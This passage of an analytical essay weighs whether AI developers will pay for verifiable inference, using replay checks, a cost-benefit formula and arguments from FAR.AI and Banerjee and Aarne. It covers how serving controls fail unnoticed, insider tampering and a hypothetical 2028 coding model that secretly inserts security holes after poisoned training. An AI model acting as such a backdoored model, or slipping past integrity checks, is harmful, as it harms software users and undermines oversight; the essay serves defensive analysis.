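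Ordinary controls don't reveal when they have failed. An approval log lists only the changes that went through approval, so it doesn't show when someone has bypassed the process. In May 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, and users found out from Grok's answers. Approval also doesn't help when the reviewers misunderstand a change, as Anthropic's engineers did when they removed the workaround for the missing tokens. A replay check tests the answers themselves, so it can expose a failed control even if nobody knows how the control failed.

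Replay supplements ordinary controls but does not replace them. The verifier itself needs access controls to keep the serving team away from it, and it can also fail without anyone noticing unless someone regularly tests whether it detects altered records.

The decision then comes down to whether the addition is worth its price. Let p be the yearly probability that ordinary controls fail unnoticed, d the chance that verification catches the failure in time, L the loss this would prevent, B the yearly value of the serving faults it finds, and C its yearly cost. Verification is worth buying if

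p · d · L + B > C

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on inference, and verification costs it $10 million a year, including staff. If p is 1%, d is 50% and B is zero, the preventable loss L has to exceed $2 billion for verification to be worth its cost. If verification also finds serving faults worth $8 million a year, the threshold falls to $400 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of p or L, but the example shows how much the case for a defence against rare attacks can depend on everyday uses such as finding faults.

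### Whether the market will pay for it

In *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI describes proving which model is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful. It argues that developers already have a reason to build such systems because they want to protect their models from insiders and tampering, and it gives Anthropic's project as an example.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that an integrity failure would damage a company's reputation, but they think market incentives alone are unlikely to get the necessary research and engineering funded. Their claim covers all of AI integrity, including audits of training data and searches for hidden backdoors, so they could be right about the field as a whole while FAR.AI is right about verifiable inference.

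Even for verifiable inference, developers may pay for only part of what security requires. A developer can find serving faults with one verifier, an ordinary log and a small sample, all of which the serving team can run. Catching an insider also requires separate staff, a log that nobody can secretly alter and random sampling that nobody can predict, but these additions find few extra bugs. A company that buys verification for its everyday benefits could easily stop at the cheaper version, which the serving team could switch off.

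Anthropic's project is mixed evidence. The company undertook it voluntarily and cited the risk of sabotage as the reason, which supports FAR.AI's view. But it has so far reported only a prototype, and outsiders can't tell which version it has built because they don't know who controls the verifier.

Customers would also bear much of the harm. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model in 2028 that secretly inserts security holes for nine months, after which governments and companies have to rewrite much of their software. Verification wouldn't catch that attack because it begins with poisoned training data, but a model swapped after release could do similar damage. In the example above, if the developer bears only a quarter of the loss, the total loss has to reach $1.6 billion instead of $400 million before the developer has a financial reason to pay for verification.

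Some developers may also prefer not to have the evidence. A failed check could be used against them in a lawsuit, and a company that lets outsiders verify its whole system can no longer make unannounced changes like the one planned for Fable. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about insiders who are executives, including those who approve the budget.

Developers who adopt confidential inference for secrecy may also gain some integrity protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technology as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data. Companies and their customers already value both, and the same hardware can attest to the software that produces the answers.

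Governments could supply the rest of the incentive. Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences, the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary security guidance, and the government to fund research and help companies share information about threats. Regulation could also create demand. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Large customers, such as banks and government departments, could act sooner than regulators by refusing to buy a model without independent evidence of what is running. A developer that didn't provide this evidence would lose sales, which would give it a financial reason to address its customers' risk.
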